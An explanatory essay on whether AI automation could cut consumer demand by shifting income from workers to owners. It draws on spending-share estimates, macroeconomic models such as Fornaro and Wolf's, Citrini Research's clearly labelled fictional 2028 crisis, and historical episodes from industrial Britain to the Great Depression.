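Rich households could make up for lost customers more easily if they already did much of the buying. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (September 2025) reported that the highest-earning tenth of Americans accounted for an estimated 49.2% of consumer spending. The estimate, by Mark Zandi, chief economist of the research company Moody's Analytics, was the highest since his data began in 1989. Many people repeated it as evidence that the rich were keeping the economy going.

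Zandi's company later corrected its method to allow for taxes, which lowered the top tenth's share of spending to 45.8% for 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, thinks the true figure must be much lower. By most estimates, the top tenth receive 30% to 37% of all income after taxes and benefits, and they save a larger share of it than other people do, so their share of spending should be smaller still. Zandi replied that he would not insist on 45% but would defend his finding that the share has risen over the past 30 to 35 years.

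In a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, the top tenth accounted for only 22.9% of spending in 2024, down slightly from 23.5% in 2014. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) describes serious weaknesses in both methods. Moody's estimates how much each income group saves and counts the rest of the group's income as spending, without observing what people buy. The survey asks people directly, but it records less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts and probably misses many of the very rich. An experimental government measure that combines the survey with the national accounts puts the top tenth's share at 25.7% in 2023, compared with 26.3% in 2000.

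In *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, Hoham and Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas use Moody's approach with an adjustment for taxes. They estimate that the top fifth accounted for 57% of spending between 2020 and mid-2025, up from 53% in the 1990s. Over the same period, its share of earnings rose from 54% to 60% and its share of wealth from 61% to 71%. So even by a method that attributes a large share of spending to the rich, that share grew more slowly than their shares of earnings and wealth.

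How much more the rich would have to spend after mass layoffs depends heavily on which estimate is right. Suppose the other nine-tenths of Americans cut their spending in half. To make up the loss, the richest tenth would have to spend about 60% more by Moody's estimate, or nearly 170% more by the survey's. Many people in the top tenth are employees, such as surgeons, lawyers and software engineers, who could lose their incomes to AI too.

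Recent spending has nevertheless grown without much help from wages. Real consumer spending rose at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to an Economist article quoted in Political Wire's *Americans Spend as if They Aren't Anxious About Costs* (2026). In Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), Dean Baker says wages could not be driving consumption, because real wages were falling and employers were adding few jobs. American Express, whose customers are relatively affluent, reported 8% more card spending than a year earlier. Discount chains Dollar General and Dollar Tree also beat sales forecasts in August, as poorer customers looked for bargains. A shift in spending towards the rich therefore need not hurt every mass-market firm.

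The New York Fed (2026) found that households earning more than $125,000 a year have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. But *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, August 2026) reported new data suggesting that poorer households were catching up, though economists warned that they might be relying on credit to do so.

Spending by the rich also depends on share prices, a risk Zandi stresses in *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026). Hoham and Yang tested how much this matters by simulating mild recessions in an economy as unequal as today's and in one resembling 1998. In the more unequal economy, a rise in unemployment or a pause in income growth reduced consumption less, because more of the spending came from people who lived partly on their assets, but a year without investment returns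 reduced it more. Both differences were small. The simulated unemployment rate rose only from 4% to 6% and benefits softened the loss, so the simulations cannot show what would happen if most jobs disappeared. But they suggest that as owners' share of spending grows, demand becomes more vulnerable to a fall in share prices and less vulnerable to layoffs.

If income were already moving to people who save most of it, Americans would probably be saving more. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the personal saving rate fell to 3.6% in March 2026, its lowest since late 2022, which they see as consistent with strain on households. The fall could also mean that rich people were spending gains on their shares, which the official measure of income leaves out.

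### Firms and machines as one another's customers

Owners can also spend on machines. As Kalecki's equation shows, firms can keep making profits without wage-earning customers if owners invest enough. Patel describes a possible "machine economy" in which robots build factories that make more robots and computers, with hardly any people involved.

Suppose machines worth 300 produce output worth 100 a year. Owners consume 20 and invest 80 in new machines, while machines worth 20 wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 60, or 20%, so next year's output is 120. If this continues, output doubles roughly every four years, although people consume only a fifth of it.

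According to the technology writer Douglas Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers* (2025), technology billionaires imagine AI agents as customers that earn cryptocurrency for their work and spend it on electricity, memory and computing power. He does not name any of these billionaires, and he doubts that this will happen.

Most of these purchases would be intermediate inputs, like the steel in a car. Services exchanged between machines would therefore replace lost customers only if someone wanted the final product, and that person could be an owner who wants only a larger data centre.

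Patel thinks a few owners who never tire of accumulating capital would be enough. Trammell agrees that such people will save more than others and may end up with most of the wealth. They might want to explore space, influence politics or fund charities on an enormous scale. Imas objects that tycoons have historically built libraries and bought luxuries, and that most people want wealth partly for the admiration it brings. Trammell answers that some people have always wanted to accumulate without limit, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives, or trusts that AI managed faithfully, could let the accumulation continue.

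Investment by the owners of automated firms would support demand even if those owners stopped buying consumer goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to American growth in the first quarter of 2026. This is a small sign that investment can play that role. But today's investors mostly expect to sell to firms that have human customers, so their behaviour is weak evidence about an economy without such customers.

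A machine economy's physical output could also grow quickly while its products lost value. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, could equally mean that the value of computation halves every 18 months. Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even as the number of transistors has grown enormously. Demand for AI may be changing this trend. Patel says that renting an H100, an AI chip several years old, costs more now than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better.

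### Whether such an economy would be declining

Real GDP can be a poor guide to what machines can produce. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, points out that statisticians calculate GDP growth as an average of the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose people spend half of their money on machine-made goods, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on human services, whose output does not grow. GDP grows by 10%. Now suppose output of machine-made goods grows by 40% a year, but people have so many of these goods that they spend only a tenth of their money on them. GDP growth drops to 4%, although the machines are improving faster.

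GDP growth could therefore slow even as abundance rises. Imas adds that people could become better off even while GDP fell, if GDP didn't count many of their gains. The benefits of a free AI tutor or doctor might be an example.

GDP can also rise while most people become poorer. Suppose that before automation an economy produces 100, of which workers consume 60, owners consume 15 and firms invest 25. After automation, it produces 150 at the same prices, of which workers consume 20, owners consume 40 and firms invest 90. Output has grown by half, but total household consumption has fallen from 75 to 60, and workers consume a third of what they did before.

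Owners in this economy are richer and its factories are busy, so it has not suffered the collapse that Martin Ford feared. But if the change lasts, mass consumption will have declined, even though official figures would show rapid growth.

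## Whether weaker spending would shrink output

Owners save whatever extra profits they don't consume, and somebody else could borrow and spend those savings. The argument's fifth premise is that neither lower interest rates nor public spending makes this happen on a large enough scale. Central banks cut interest rates partly to prevent such shortfalls, so a defender of the premise has to explain why rate cuts would fail.

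### How a lower interest rate can fill the gap

The economy from Kalecki's equation produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. After automation, firms pay only 50 of every 100 in wages. For output to stay at 100, someone else has to buy the 10 that workers no longer can. Suppose owners save all of their extra 10 of income.

When people want to save more than others want to borrow, interest rates tend to fall, and a central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate. Suppose a $1 million warehouse would earn a developer $50,000 a year after upkeep. If she borrowed the full cost at 6%, she would pay $60,000 a year in interest and lose money. At 4%, she would pay $40,000 and make a profit, so she would borrow the owners' savings and use them to pay builders. Cheaper loans also lead households to buy more houses and cars.

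If each one-point cut in interest rates adds 2.5 to this kind of spending, a four-point cut adds 10 and output stays at 100. If the central bank can cut by only three points, the cut adds 7.5, which is 2.5 too little. With a multiplier of 2, that shortfall reduces output by 5, much less than the full loss of wages would if nothing offset it.

The model that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use to explain excessive layoffs has no saving or interest rates. In an appendix, they call the interest-rate offset the deepest objection to their argument. They accept that without frictions the lost sales would be a pecuniary externality, a harm that works only through prices. For example, a family that bids for a house raises the price for other buyers, but the seller gains what those buyers lose. In standard theory, such effects do not justify a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore limit the case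 for their automation tax to times when interest rates are already near zero or displaced workers cannot borrow.

### When lower rates are not enough

The zero lower bound exists because people can hold cash instead of accepting a negative rate. But borrowers care about the real rate. With inflation at 2%, a rate of zero is a real rate of −2%, since the borrower repays with money that buys less. If the natural rate is −3%, the real rate is still one point too high. If weak spending then turns 2% inflation into 1% deflation, the real rate rises to +1% and the gap grows to four points. A slump that reaches the zero lower bound can therefore deepen even if no further jobs disappear.

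A laid-off accountant who expects to earn a good salary after a year of retraining could keep up her spending with a loan, but few banks will lend against wages she might earn later. A lower interest rate doesn't help her, but it can still encourage the developer to build, so total output need not fall. Because she cuts her spending more, the central bank has to reduce rates further, which brings them closer to the lower bound. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right that markets work badly in this case, but the damage could be to her standard of living rather than to GDP.

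### A slump or a boom from the same automation

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model that includes both the loss of wages and the central bank's response. Nine-tenths of people are workers who own nothing and spend everything they earn. The other tenth own all the machines and enjoy wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages in dollars adjust slowly. AI lets machines take over more tasks, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43% over a few years.

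Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was. In this model the interest rate determines how much wealth owners want to hold, and so how much they consume and invest. If the rate doesn't change, their spending stays at 40. Workers receive and spend the rest of output, so

output = 40 ÷ capital share.

This gives output of 100 before automation and 40 ÷ 0.43, or about 93, afterwards. A shift of only three percentage points from workers to owners reduces output by 7%. Firms invest no more than before, because weak sales offset their reason to buy more machines.

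If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology raises output by 10%. At first, firms invest heavily and workers consume less, because workers' share of output falls before the new machines have added much to production. Later, output grows enough that workers' smaller share is worth more than what they had at the start.

In a third case, the central bank aims for full employment but cannot bring the real interest rate below zero. The table shows where the economy settles in each case, according to Fornaro and Wolf's equations.

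| | Before automation | Real rate held fixed | Full employment | Real rate cannot go below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 | 102 |
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| Real policy rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | −0.4% | 0% |

In the last column, the economy produces about 7% less than it could, and workers consume less than before AI. The zero lower bound prevents most of the growth in this example, but output is still slightly higher than at the start. Output shrinks only when the central bank doesn't respond at all, a case Fornaro and Wolf use as a benchmark, not a forecast. They say they don't consider a slump the most likely outcome.

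A central bank that wants the boom has to tolerate some inflation in the early years. While machines are taking over tasks and productivity has not yet risen much, firms will employ everyone only if real wages fall. If wages have to lose 5% of their purchasing power and employers don't cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise by about 5%. A central bank that refused to allow this would have to accept job losses. Kevin Warsh, then a candidate to lead the Federal Reserve, had argued that AI would push prices down by raising productivity. Fornaro and Wolf expect that effect to dominate eventually, but they warn that a central bank could first face high inflation and a weak job market together. They suggest that employment subsidies could ease both.

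### How much room a central bank would have

Fornaro and Wolf set the floor for the real rate at zero to keep the model simple. With inflation at 2%, a central bank could cut the real rate to about −2%, well below the −0.4% that their example requires. Their trap would therefore not occur under an ordinary inflation target.

A larger fall in wages could still shrink output. If the capital share rose to 50% in the same model, the natural rate would drop to about −1.9%. A central bank with a 2% inflation target would therefore be close to the limit of how far it could cut interest rates once the labour share had fallen by about ten percentage points, from 60% to 50%. The labour share falls by the same amount in Citrini Research's fictional crisis, from 56% to 46%. The threshold is rough, since it depends on how much owners value holding wealth and on where interest rates start. Fornaro and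 Wolf call their choice of numbers highly speculative.

Their starting point is close to recent conditions. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.5% and 3.75% and inflation was a little under 3%, so the real rate was below 1%. The Fed could cut its rate by about three and a half points before reaching zero. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 it cut by about five points, and the economy still fell into a deep recession. So the Fed could probably offset a moderate shift of income to owners, but it might not be able to offset one that came with a banking crisis. It could also buy long-term bonds to lower the rates that companies and homebuyers pay, though economists disagree about how much this helps.

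### What past improvements in technology did to employment

Economists have tested whether better technology reduces employment in the short run. The reasoning is that if a factory's prices and its customers' spending stay the same, a 2% rise in productivity lets it meet its orders with about 2% less work. Jobs recover once prices fall, or once the central bank cuts rates enough to raise spending.

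In 1999 the economist Jordi Galí looked for this effect in American data since the Second World War. To separate technological improvements from other shocks, he assumed that only technology can change productivity permanently. He found that hours worked fell after an improvement. In 2006 Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball instead measured technology directly, correcting for how hard firms were using their workers and machines. They found that when technology improved, hours and business investment fell sharply at first and output hardly changed. After several years, hours and investment had returned to normal and output had risen strongly.

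The first result is disputed. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson showed in 2003 that Galí's method gives the opposite result, a rise in hours, when applied to the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate. Galí and two other colleagues also found that the economy's response changed over time, and that from 1979 the Federal Reserve responded to changes in technology much as an ideal central bank in their model would.

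These studies support part of the fifth premise, since spending can take years to catch up with what an economy can produce, but they do not support the idea that it never catches up. They also measure the average effect of many improvements, most of which probably moved little income from workers to owners, so they cannot show how long recovery would take if machines replaced most workers.

### When investment follows sales

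The outcome looks much worse if firms invest in proportion to their sales, however cheap borrowing is. Imas added investment to his numerical economy to see whether it would prevent the collapse. Before AI, firms invest 15 out of an output of 100. Households spend 62 cents of each dollar of income, or 62 in total, so their baseline purchases must be 23 for spending to equal output (23 + 62 + 15 = 100).

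The labour share then falls to 5%, and households spend only 23.5 cents of each dollar. At an output of 100, they would buy 23 + 23.5, or 46.5. Firms would have to invest the other 53.5, which Imas considers unrealistic unless they find many more profitable projects. If they continue to invest 15% of what they sell, output settles at

23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 37.

Without investment, output in his model falls to 52. Adding investment makes the result worse because investment drops from 15 to less than 6 as sales fall. If firms kept investing 15 regardless of sales, output would settle at about 50.

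Imas concludes that ordinary monetary policy would not help, because workers would have no income and owners would already have all they wanted. Fornaro and Wolf disagree, largely because the firms in their model borrow and build more when interest rates fall. If the interest rate is fixed, the two models give similar results. Fornaro and Wolf's formula gives an output of 40 ÷ 0.95, or about 42, if the labour share drops to 5%. The models therefore differ in how strongly investment responds to lower rates.

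That response could be strong while firms are still replacing workers, because replacing them takes computers, power stations and perhaps robots. It would be weaker once they had finished, unless owners wanted to keep building for its own sake, as in Patel's machine economy. A central bank might therefore have more trouble ten years after the layoffs than during them, as Fornaro and Wolf's results also suggest. In their model, the natural rate first rises because firms invest so much, and falls below its old level only after the investment boom ends.

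### Decline from too little saving

Automation could also shrink an economy by leaving people unable to save enough. *Robots Are Us*, a 2015 paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, describes a world in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Some of the young write code, which firms use with machines to make goods. The others provide a service that code cannot replace, and the paper uses prayers to represent it.

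An invention then makes code last longer. Coders become more valuable, wages rise, people save more and the economy booms. But as old code accumulates, firms need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff says in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that living coders end up competing with dead ones. His example is chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat human players since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

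In this model the young pay for the next generation's machines out of their wages. Suppose they earn 100 and save 20. If their wages fall to 75 and they save the same fraction, they save 15, so the next generation has a quarter fewer machines. Its workers are then less productive and earn less too. The old don't make up the difference, because they spend everything before they die.

Imas describes one of the paper's simulations, in which people save little and code becomes much more durable. National income first rises by 7.8% and later falls to 4.2% below its starting point. Wages end up 25% lower and the stock of machines 65% lower. When people save much more, the same improvement in code leaves them permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so the decline would take generations and a government would have decades to respond.

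Kotlikoff describes the process as demand limiting supply, but he uses "demand" to mean young people's ability to buy machines to own in old age, which is saving. His argument differs from Martin Ford's, despite the similar wording, because no goods go unsold in this model. Machines become scarce, so the return on owning them rises, whereas in Fornaro and Wolf's model the natural rate of interest eventually falls. Interest rates would therefore help to show which kind of decline was under way. The cures also differ, since encouraging people to spend more would help in a slump but make a shortage of savings worse.

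Rich households spend little of their extra wealth, which is evidence against a shortage of capital. If they enjoy owning wealth for its own sake, they may never spend it down as the old do in *Robots Are Us*. Kotlikoff replies that there is little sign of people in rich countries saving for later generations, and that wealthy owners could move their capital abroad. But their descendants would still own that capital, so there would be a shortage at home only if the owners kept it abroad and foreigners did not invest in its place.

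Related models suggest that small improvements in automation can do the most harm. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that in some cases small gains in robot productivity make later generations worse off while large gains make them better off. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, reach a similar result in a model where machines are not scarce. They study careers in which junior jobs teach the skills that senior jobs require. If machines do the junior work, fewer people choose these careers because they would earn less early in life, and the economy later has fewer experienced workers. Long-run output falls when automation saves little money. In both models, the harm occurs when the direct gain from the machines is too small to make up for their side effects.

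### The 2028 crisis imagined by Citrini Research

A crash would require a faster cause than a shortage of savings. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes how one might unfold, through a fictional memo dated June 2028. James van Geelen, the firm's founder and the top finance writer on Substack according to Fortune (2026), wrote the scenario from an idea by the investor Alap Shah. He presents it as a thought exercise, not a prediction. The scenario has the following steps.

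1. Companies use AI coding agents to copy software they used to rent, or threaten to do so and win large discounts. Software firms also charge for each user, so a client that dismisses 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software firms respond by dismissing their own staff and buying more AI.
2. Consumers let AI agents shop for them. The agents find the cheapest delivery, insurance and travel, and firms that depended on commissions and customers' habits lose their profit margins.
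3. Dismissed professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. People like her compete with existing drivers and push down their pay.
4. Well-paid people live on their savings for two or three quarters, so spending falls later than employment does. People who still have jobs save more because they are afraid of losing them. By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.
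5. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend to businesses outside the banking system. Life insurers hold many of these loans. Regulators tell them to keep more capital against possible losses, but they can raise it only on poor terms because markets are already seizing up. Share prices crash in November 2027.
6. People with excellent credit records lose the incomes on which banks based their mortgages. By June 2028 house prices have fallen by 11% in a year in San Francisco, unemployment is 10.2%, and share prices are 38% below their peak.

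This scenario has no large rise in unemployment until 2027, so the low unemployment of November 2026 doesn't refute it. But the scenario depends on some doubtful numbers. For example, Citrini Research calculates that losing 2% of white-collar jobs would reduce discretionary spending by 3% to 4%, partly because it assumes the top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. Other estimates of that share run from about 23% to 46%.

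The scenario also largely omits what consumers gain in the second step. If a homebuyer's agent charges 1% instead of 2.5%, the buyer and seller of a $500,000 house keep $7,500 that the agent used to earn, and they can spend it on other things. The agent may have to cut back sharply, but total spending falls only by the amount that the agent's reduction in spending exceeds the buyer's and seller's extra purchases.

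### Objections to the scenario

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, began its reply to the essay with the national accounts. If measured output rises, households, firms, the government or foreigners must be buying it. This is a good objection to the scenario's "ghost GDP", output that supposedly appears in the statistics without circulating through the economy. In the scenario, technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and this money reaches builders, chip makers and their employees. But the accounts don't rule out the scenario's slump, in which GDP falls from 2027, because output and spending can fall together.

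Citadel Securities also expects AI to spread more slowly than it improves. New technologies have usually followed an S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the remaining uses become less profitable. In February 2026 the share of Americans using AI at work every day was fairly stable, and job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. These figures are weak evidence about 2027, because adoption on an S-curve also looks slow just before it speeds up.

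The cost of computing could also slow the replacement of workers. If firms tried to replace most office workers at once, they would need far more chips and electricity, which would raise the price of computing until some workers were cheaper again. In April, Frank Flight of Citadel Securities argued that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, so a task twice as complex would need four times as much (Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*). This constraint is real but may weaken quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, AI went from costing more than a freelancer to costing less in four months, mainly because it succeeded more often within the same budget.

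Citadel Securities lists five requirements for a lasting slump: much faster adoption, machines replacing nearly all labour, unlimited growth in computing, little new investment, and no fiscal response. The second seems too strict, because in Fornaro and Wolf's model a three-point fall in the labour share is enough to cause a slump if the central bank does nothing. The list also omits the central bank's response, which determines whether that model produces a slump or a boom.

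Citrini Research argues that cutting interest rates to zero would not help, since an AI agent could still do a $180,000-a-year product manager's work for $200 a month. Lower rates would not restore her job, but they could keep output from falling if they led somebody to buy or build something else, even if she ended up with a smaller share of what the economy produces.

### Why most spirals stop

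A loop in which each loss causes another usually ends by itself, although Citrini Research claims that the spiral it describes has no natural brake.

Suppose layoffs reduce spending by 2, and each dollar of lost spending causes a further loss of 60 cents in the next round. The multiplier formula gives a total loss of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 5. The table shows how the total depends on the strength of this feedback.

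| Further loss per dollar lost | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| $0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 5 |
| $0.80 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 10 |
| $1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No limit |

The losses shrink with each round as long as a dollar of lost spending causes less than a dollar of further loss. This is normally true because much spending doesn't depend on this month's sales. Pensioners still receive their pensions, governments still pay teachers, and people who lose their jobs draw on savings and benefits and pay less tax.

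Automation weakens the feedback between household income and spending. In Imas's model without investment, households before AI cut spending by 62 cents for each dollar of income they lose. After AI they cut it by only 23.5 cents, because most income then goes to owners who hardly adjust their consumption. The multiplier falls from 2.6 to 1.3, so a new shock would spread less than before, although the economy after AI produces much less than it could.

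Other reactions can make the feedback stronger. Firms with falling sales may cancel investments or, as in Citrini Research's scenario, replace more workers to protect their profits. People who still have jobs may save more out of fear. Suppose each dollar of loss causes 50 cents of further loss through lost income, 20 cents through cancelled investment and 10 cents through extra saving. The feedback is then 80 cents per dollar, and the same initial shock causes twice the total loss that it would at 60 cents.

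In this scenario, AI also keeps improving and causes new layoffs every year, which the table leaves out. If each year brought a new loss of 2 with a feedback of 60 cents, output would fall by about 5 a year compared with its earlier path. This decline could continue for years, but it could not accelerate forever, because firms can replace each worker only once and wages cannot fall below zero. It would also be easier to slow than a sudden crash, because a central bank would have several years to respond.

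### How debt could turn a slump into a crash

Debt makes spirals more dangerous because payments stay the same when incomes fall. If the product manager pays $4,000 a month on her mortgage, she owes $48,000 a year, more than she earns from driving. She has to use savings, sell the house or default. In the meantime she stops buying almost everything else, so her spending falls more than it would from the loss of income alone.

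Default becomes likely when a borrower owes more than her house is worth. Citrini Research's borrowers made down payments of 20%. If a $1 million house with an $800,000 mortgage fell 11% in price, it would be worth $890,000, and the borrower could sell it and repay the bank with $90,000 left before selling costs. The bank would risk a loss only if prices fell by more than 20%, or somewhat more if she had already repaid part of the loan. That could happen if thousands of people in the same city had to sell at once and potential buyers had lost their incomes too.

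American home loans total about $13 trillion, compared with about $2.5 trillion of private credit, so losses on mortgages could do far more harm than losses on software loans. Even in Citrini Research's scenario, missed mortgage payments in June 2028 are still well below their 2008 level, and a full mortgage crisis later that year is only a possibility.

If lenders did take large losses, they might stop financing new projects just when the economy needed somebody to borrow the owners' savings. The developer from the first example might then find no bank willing to lend her $1 million at 4%, even though the central bank had cut its own rate to zero. Central banks can respond with measures such as lending to banks and buying mortgage bonds, which Citrini Research accepts can repair the financial side of the crisis. Workers would still be without their lost wages, but the slump would then come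 from weak demand, which lower rates or public spending can still relieve.

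## What past labour-saving shocks did to consumer economies

Machines have eliminated whole occupations, and some towns have lost much of their industry within a decade. Machines alone did not cause a lasting fall in a country's output in any of the best-studied cases. However, the people who lost their work often fared much worse than the economy around them. The buyers who kept sales up differed from case to case.

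### Britain's long pause in wages

Between about 1770 and 1860, Britain moved much of its manufacturing from cottages to powered factories. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners, and Allen (2009) named the period after him in *Engels' pause*. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (what wages could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

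In Allen's account, owners' investment made up for much of the consumption that workers could not afford. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s.

Owners had good reason to invest, because the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Each new factory job required machinery, housing and roads in nearly fixed proportions, so capital was scarce. By mid-century, investment had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. AI might not repeat this second stage, because if machines can do the work alone, building more of them does not make workers scarcer.

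Crafts is the main critic of this account, using newer estimates of national output in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020).

| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Allen | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +38% |
| What wages could buy | +12% | +21% |
| Labour share | 55% to 49% | 57% to 59% |

Allen and Crafts can disagree about the labour share while agreeing that wages lagged, because the price of cloth fell much faster than the price of food. A mill might sell £100 of cloth and pay £60 in wages, a labour share of 60%. If its workers then produce 25% more cloth for the same pay and the price falls by 20%, sales, wages and the labour share all stay the same. But workers who spend most of their money on bread and rent are hardly better off. Allen calculated the labour share from what wages could buy, whereas Crafts compared wages with the prices of everything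 Britain produced. Prices do not explain the whole dispute, since Allen also finds a fall in the labour share, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, when he uses each year's prices.

Workers may also have earned more than either table column implies. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to people hired by the year and concluded that estimates based on daily wages are too low for this period. Crafts reports that their series rises 35% between 1780 and 1840, though he sees no good reason to prefer it.

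If Crafts is right, the growing profits came mostly at the expense of landowners, whose rents fell from 22% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860. Britain would then be a poor test of what happens when income moves from workers to owners. If Allen is right, income did move that way, and output kept growing. But the shift took several generations, and high returns led owners to invest their savings in new factories. The fear today is that the shift would be rapid and that owners would then find too few profitable projects to invest in.

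### Foreign buyers for British cloth

British households could not have bought so much cotton cloth at a profitable price. Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor (2008), in *Made in America?*, report that by the 1850s the cotton industry sold about 60% of its output abroad. When they almost eliminated Britain's trading partners from a model of Britain, North America and the rest of the world, British income per person rose by only 5% from the 1760s, compared with the actual 45%. Cuenca Esteban (1997) reports that exports had taken a growing share of British industrial output almost continuously since 1723.

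This is weak support for Martin Ford's view that an automating economy needs outside customers, because Britain spent its export earnings on imports, chiefly food and raw materials. Clark and colleagues assume in their model that exports and imports are equal in value, and by Kalecki's reasoning, balanced trade adds nothing to total demand. Trade helped Britain because the new machines made only a few products, and merchants could exchange surplus cloth for grain. If machines everywhere could make nearly everything, countries would have less need for such exchanges.

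### Spinners and weavers

National averages don't show what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and many fitted spinning around seasonal farm work. Between 1760 and 1830, new machines raised a spinner's output more than a hundredfold. By 1851, the new spinning factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

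Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared reports from individual places. Around 1770, a travelling writer reported paid work for women almost everywhere. Of the 1,563 parishes that reported to a royal commission in 1834, 34% had little or irregular work for women and another 14% had none. These reports cannot show how many former spinners were out of work, and other changes in farming may also have contributed to the shortage. But they suggest that for two generations new jobs for women did not replace the old ones. By contrast, girls who grew up after American telephone exchanges were automated found other work quickly.

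Handloom weavers at first gained from the same machines, because people had to weave the cheap factory yarn. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) describes how demand for them soared. Their numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to figures Crafts cites, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. As power looms spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers remained by 1850. So when automating one task raises demand for the people who do the next one, as AI may now be doing for senior software developers, the gain can last only until machines can do that task too.

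### American farms

Farming employed 41% of US workers in 1900, 22% in 1930, 16% in 1945 and 4% in 1970, according to a 2005 history by the Department of Agriculture. David George, the investor whom Lichtenberg quotes, says farm output nearly tripled as these jobs disappeared.

George dates the loss of farm jobs to the early twentieth century, which makes the adjustment look faster than it was. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that the number of farm workers fell by only about a tenth between 1900 and 1930. Farming's share of employment halved mainly because factories, shops and offices were growing. Most of the farm jobs disappeared after 1940, while war production and then a long boom created other jobs. Many older farmers stayed on the land while their children left.

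The years between the world wars were much harder. During the First World War, farmers had borrowed to buy land at high prices. Europe's farms then recovered, tractors replaced horses, and land that had grown their feed could grow food for sale. A bushel of wheat sold for more than $2 in 1919 and less than 40 cents in 1932. In 1933 alone, lenders foreclosed on nearly 4% of American farms.

Food is a clear example of satiation. If farmers grow 10% more wheat and the price has to fall by 25% before people will buy it, their combined revenue falls by 17.5%. Each farmer still gains by buying a tractor, because one farm's harvest hardly changes the price. The economist Willard Cochrane later called this the agricultural treadmill. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model are in a similar situation, except that most of what farmers lost went to buyers as cheaper food.

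The American economy grew strongly in the 1920s despite farm distress, when other industries had growing payrolls and could sell to their own workers. Farm distress did more damage after 1929. In *Farm Product Prices, Redistribution, and the Early U.S. Great Depression* (2021), Joshua Hausman, Paul Rhode and Johannes Wieland estimated that falling crop prices may explain 10% to 30% of the drop in American output in 1930. Car sales fell most in crop-growing areas. Farmers, many of them in debt, cut their spending sharply, and the people who gained from cheap crops did not increase theirs enough to make up for it.

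This is some of the best historical evidence that moving income from one group to another can reduce total spending, although the shift came more from a collapse in prices than from a sudden spread of tractors. Joseph Stiglitz and several colleagues went further in a 2012 paper, arguing that rising farm productivity had trapped people in a shrinking industry and that their poverty helped cause the Depression. Their mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for the role of banks and money is much stronger.

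### Did machines cause the Great Depression?

By 1933 about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and many people blamed machines. Technocracy, a group led by the engineer Howard Scott, drew wide attention in late 1932 by arguing that modern machinery had made most labour unnecessary and that an economy based on wages and prices could not survive the change.

Automation does not explain the job losses of the Great Depression. National output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, whereas factories that had replaced workers with machines would have produced about as much as before. Firms also sharply reduced their purchases of new equipment, and no new machine spread across most industries in the months after the summer of 1929.

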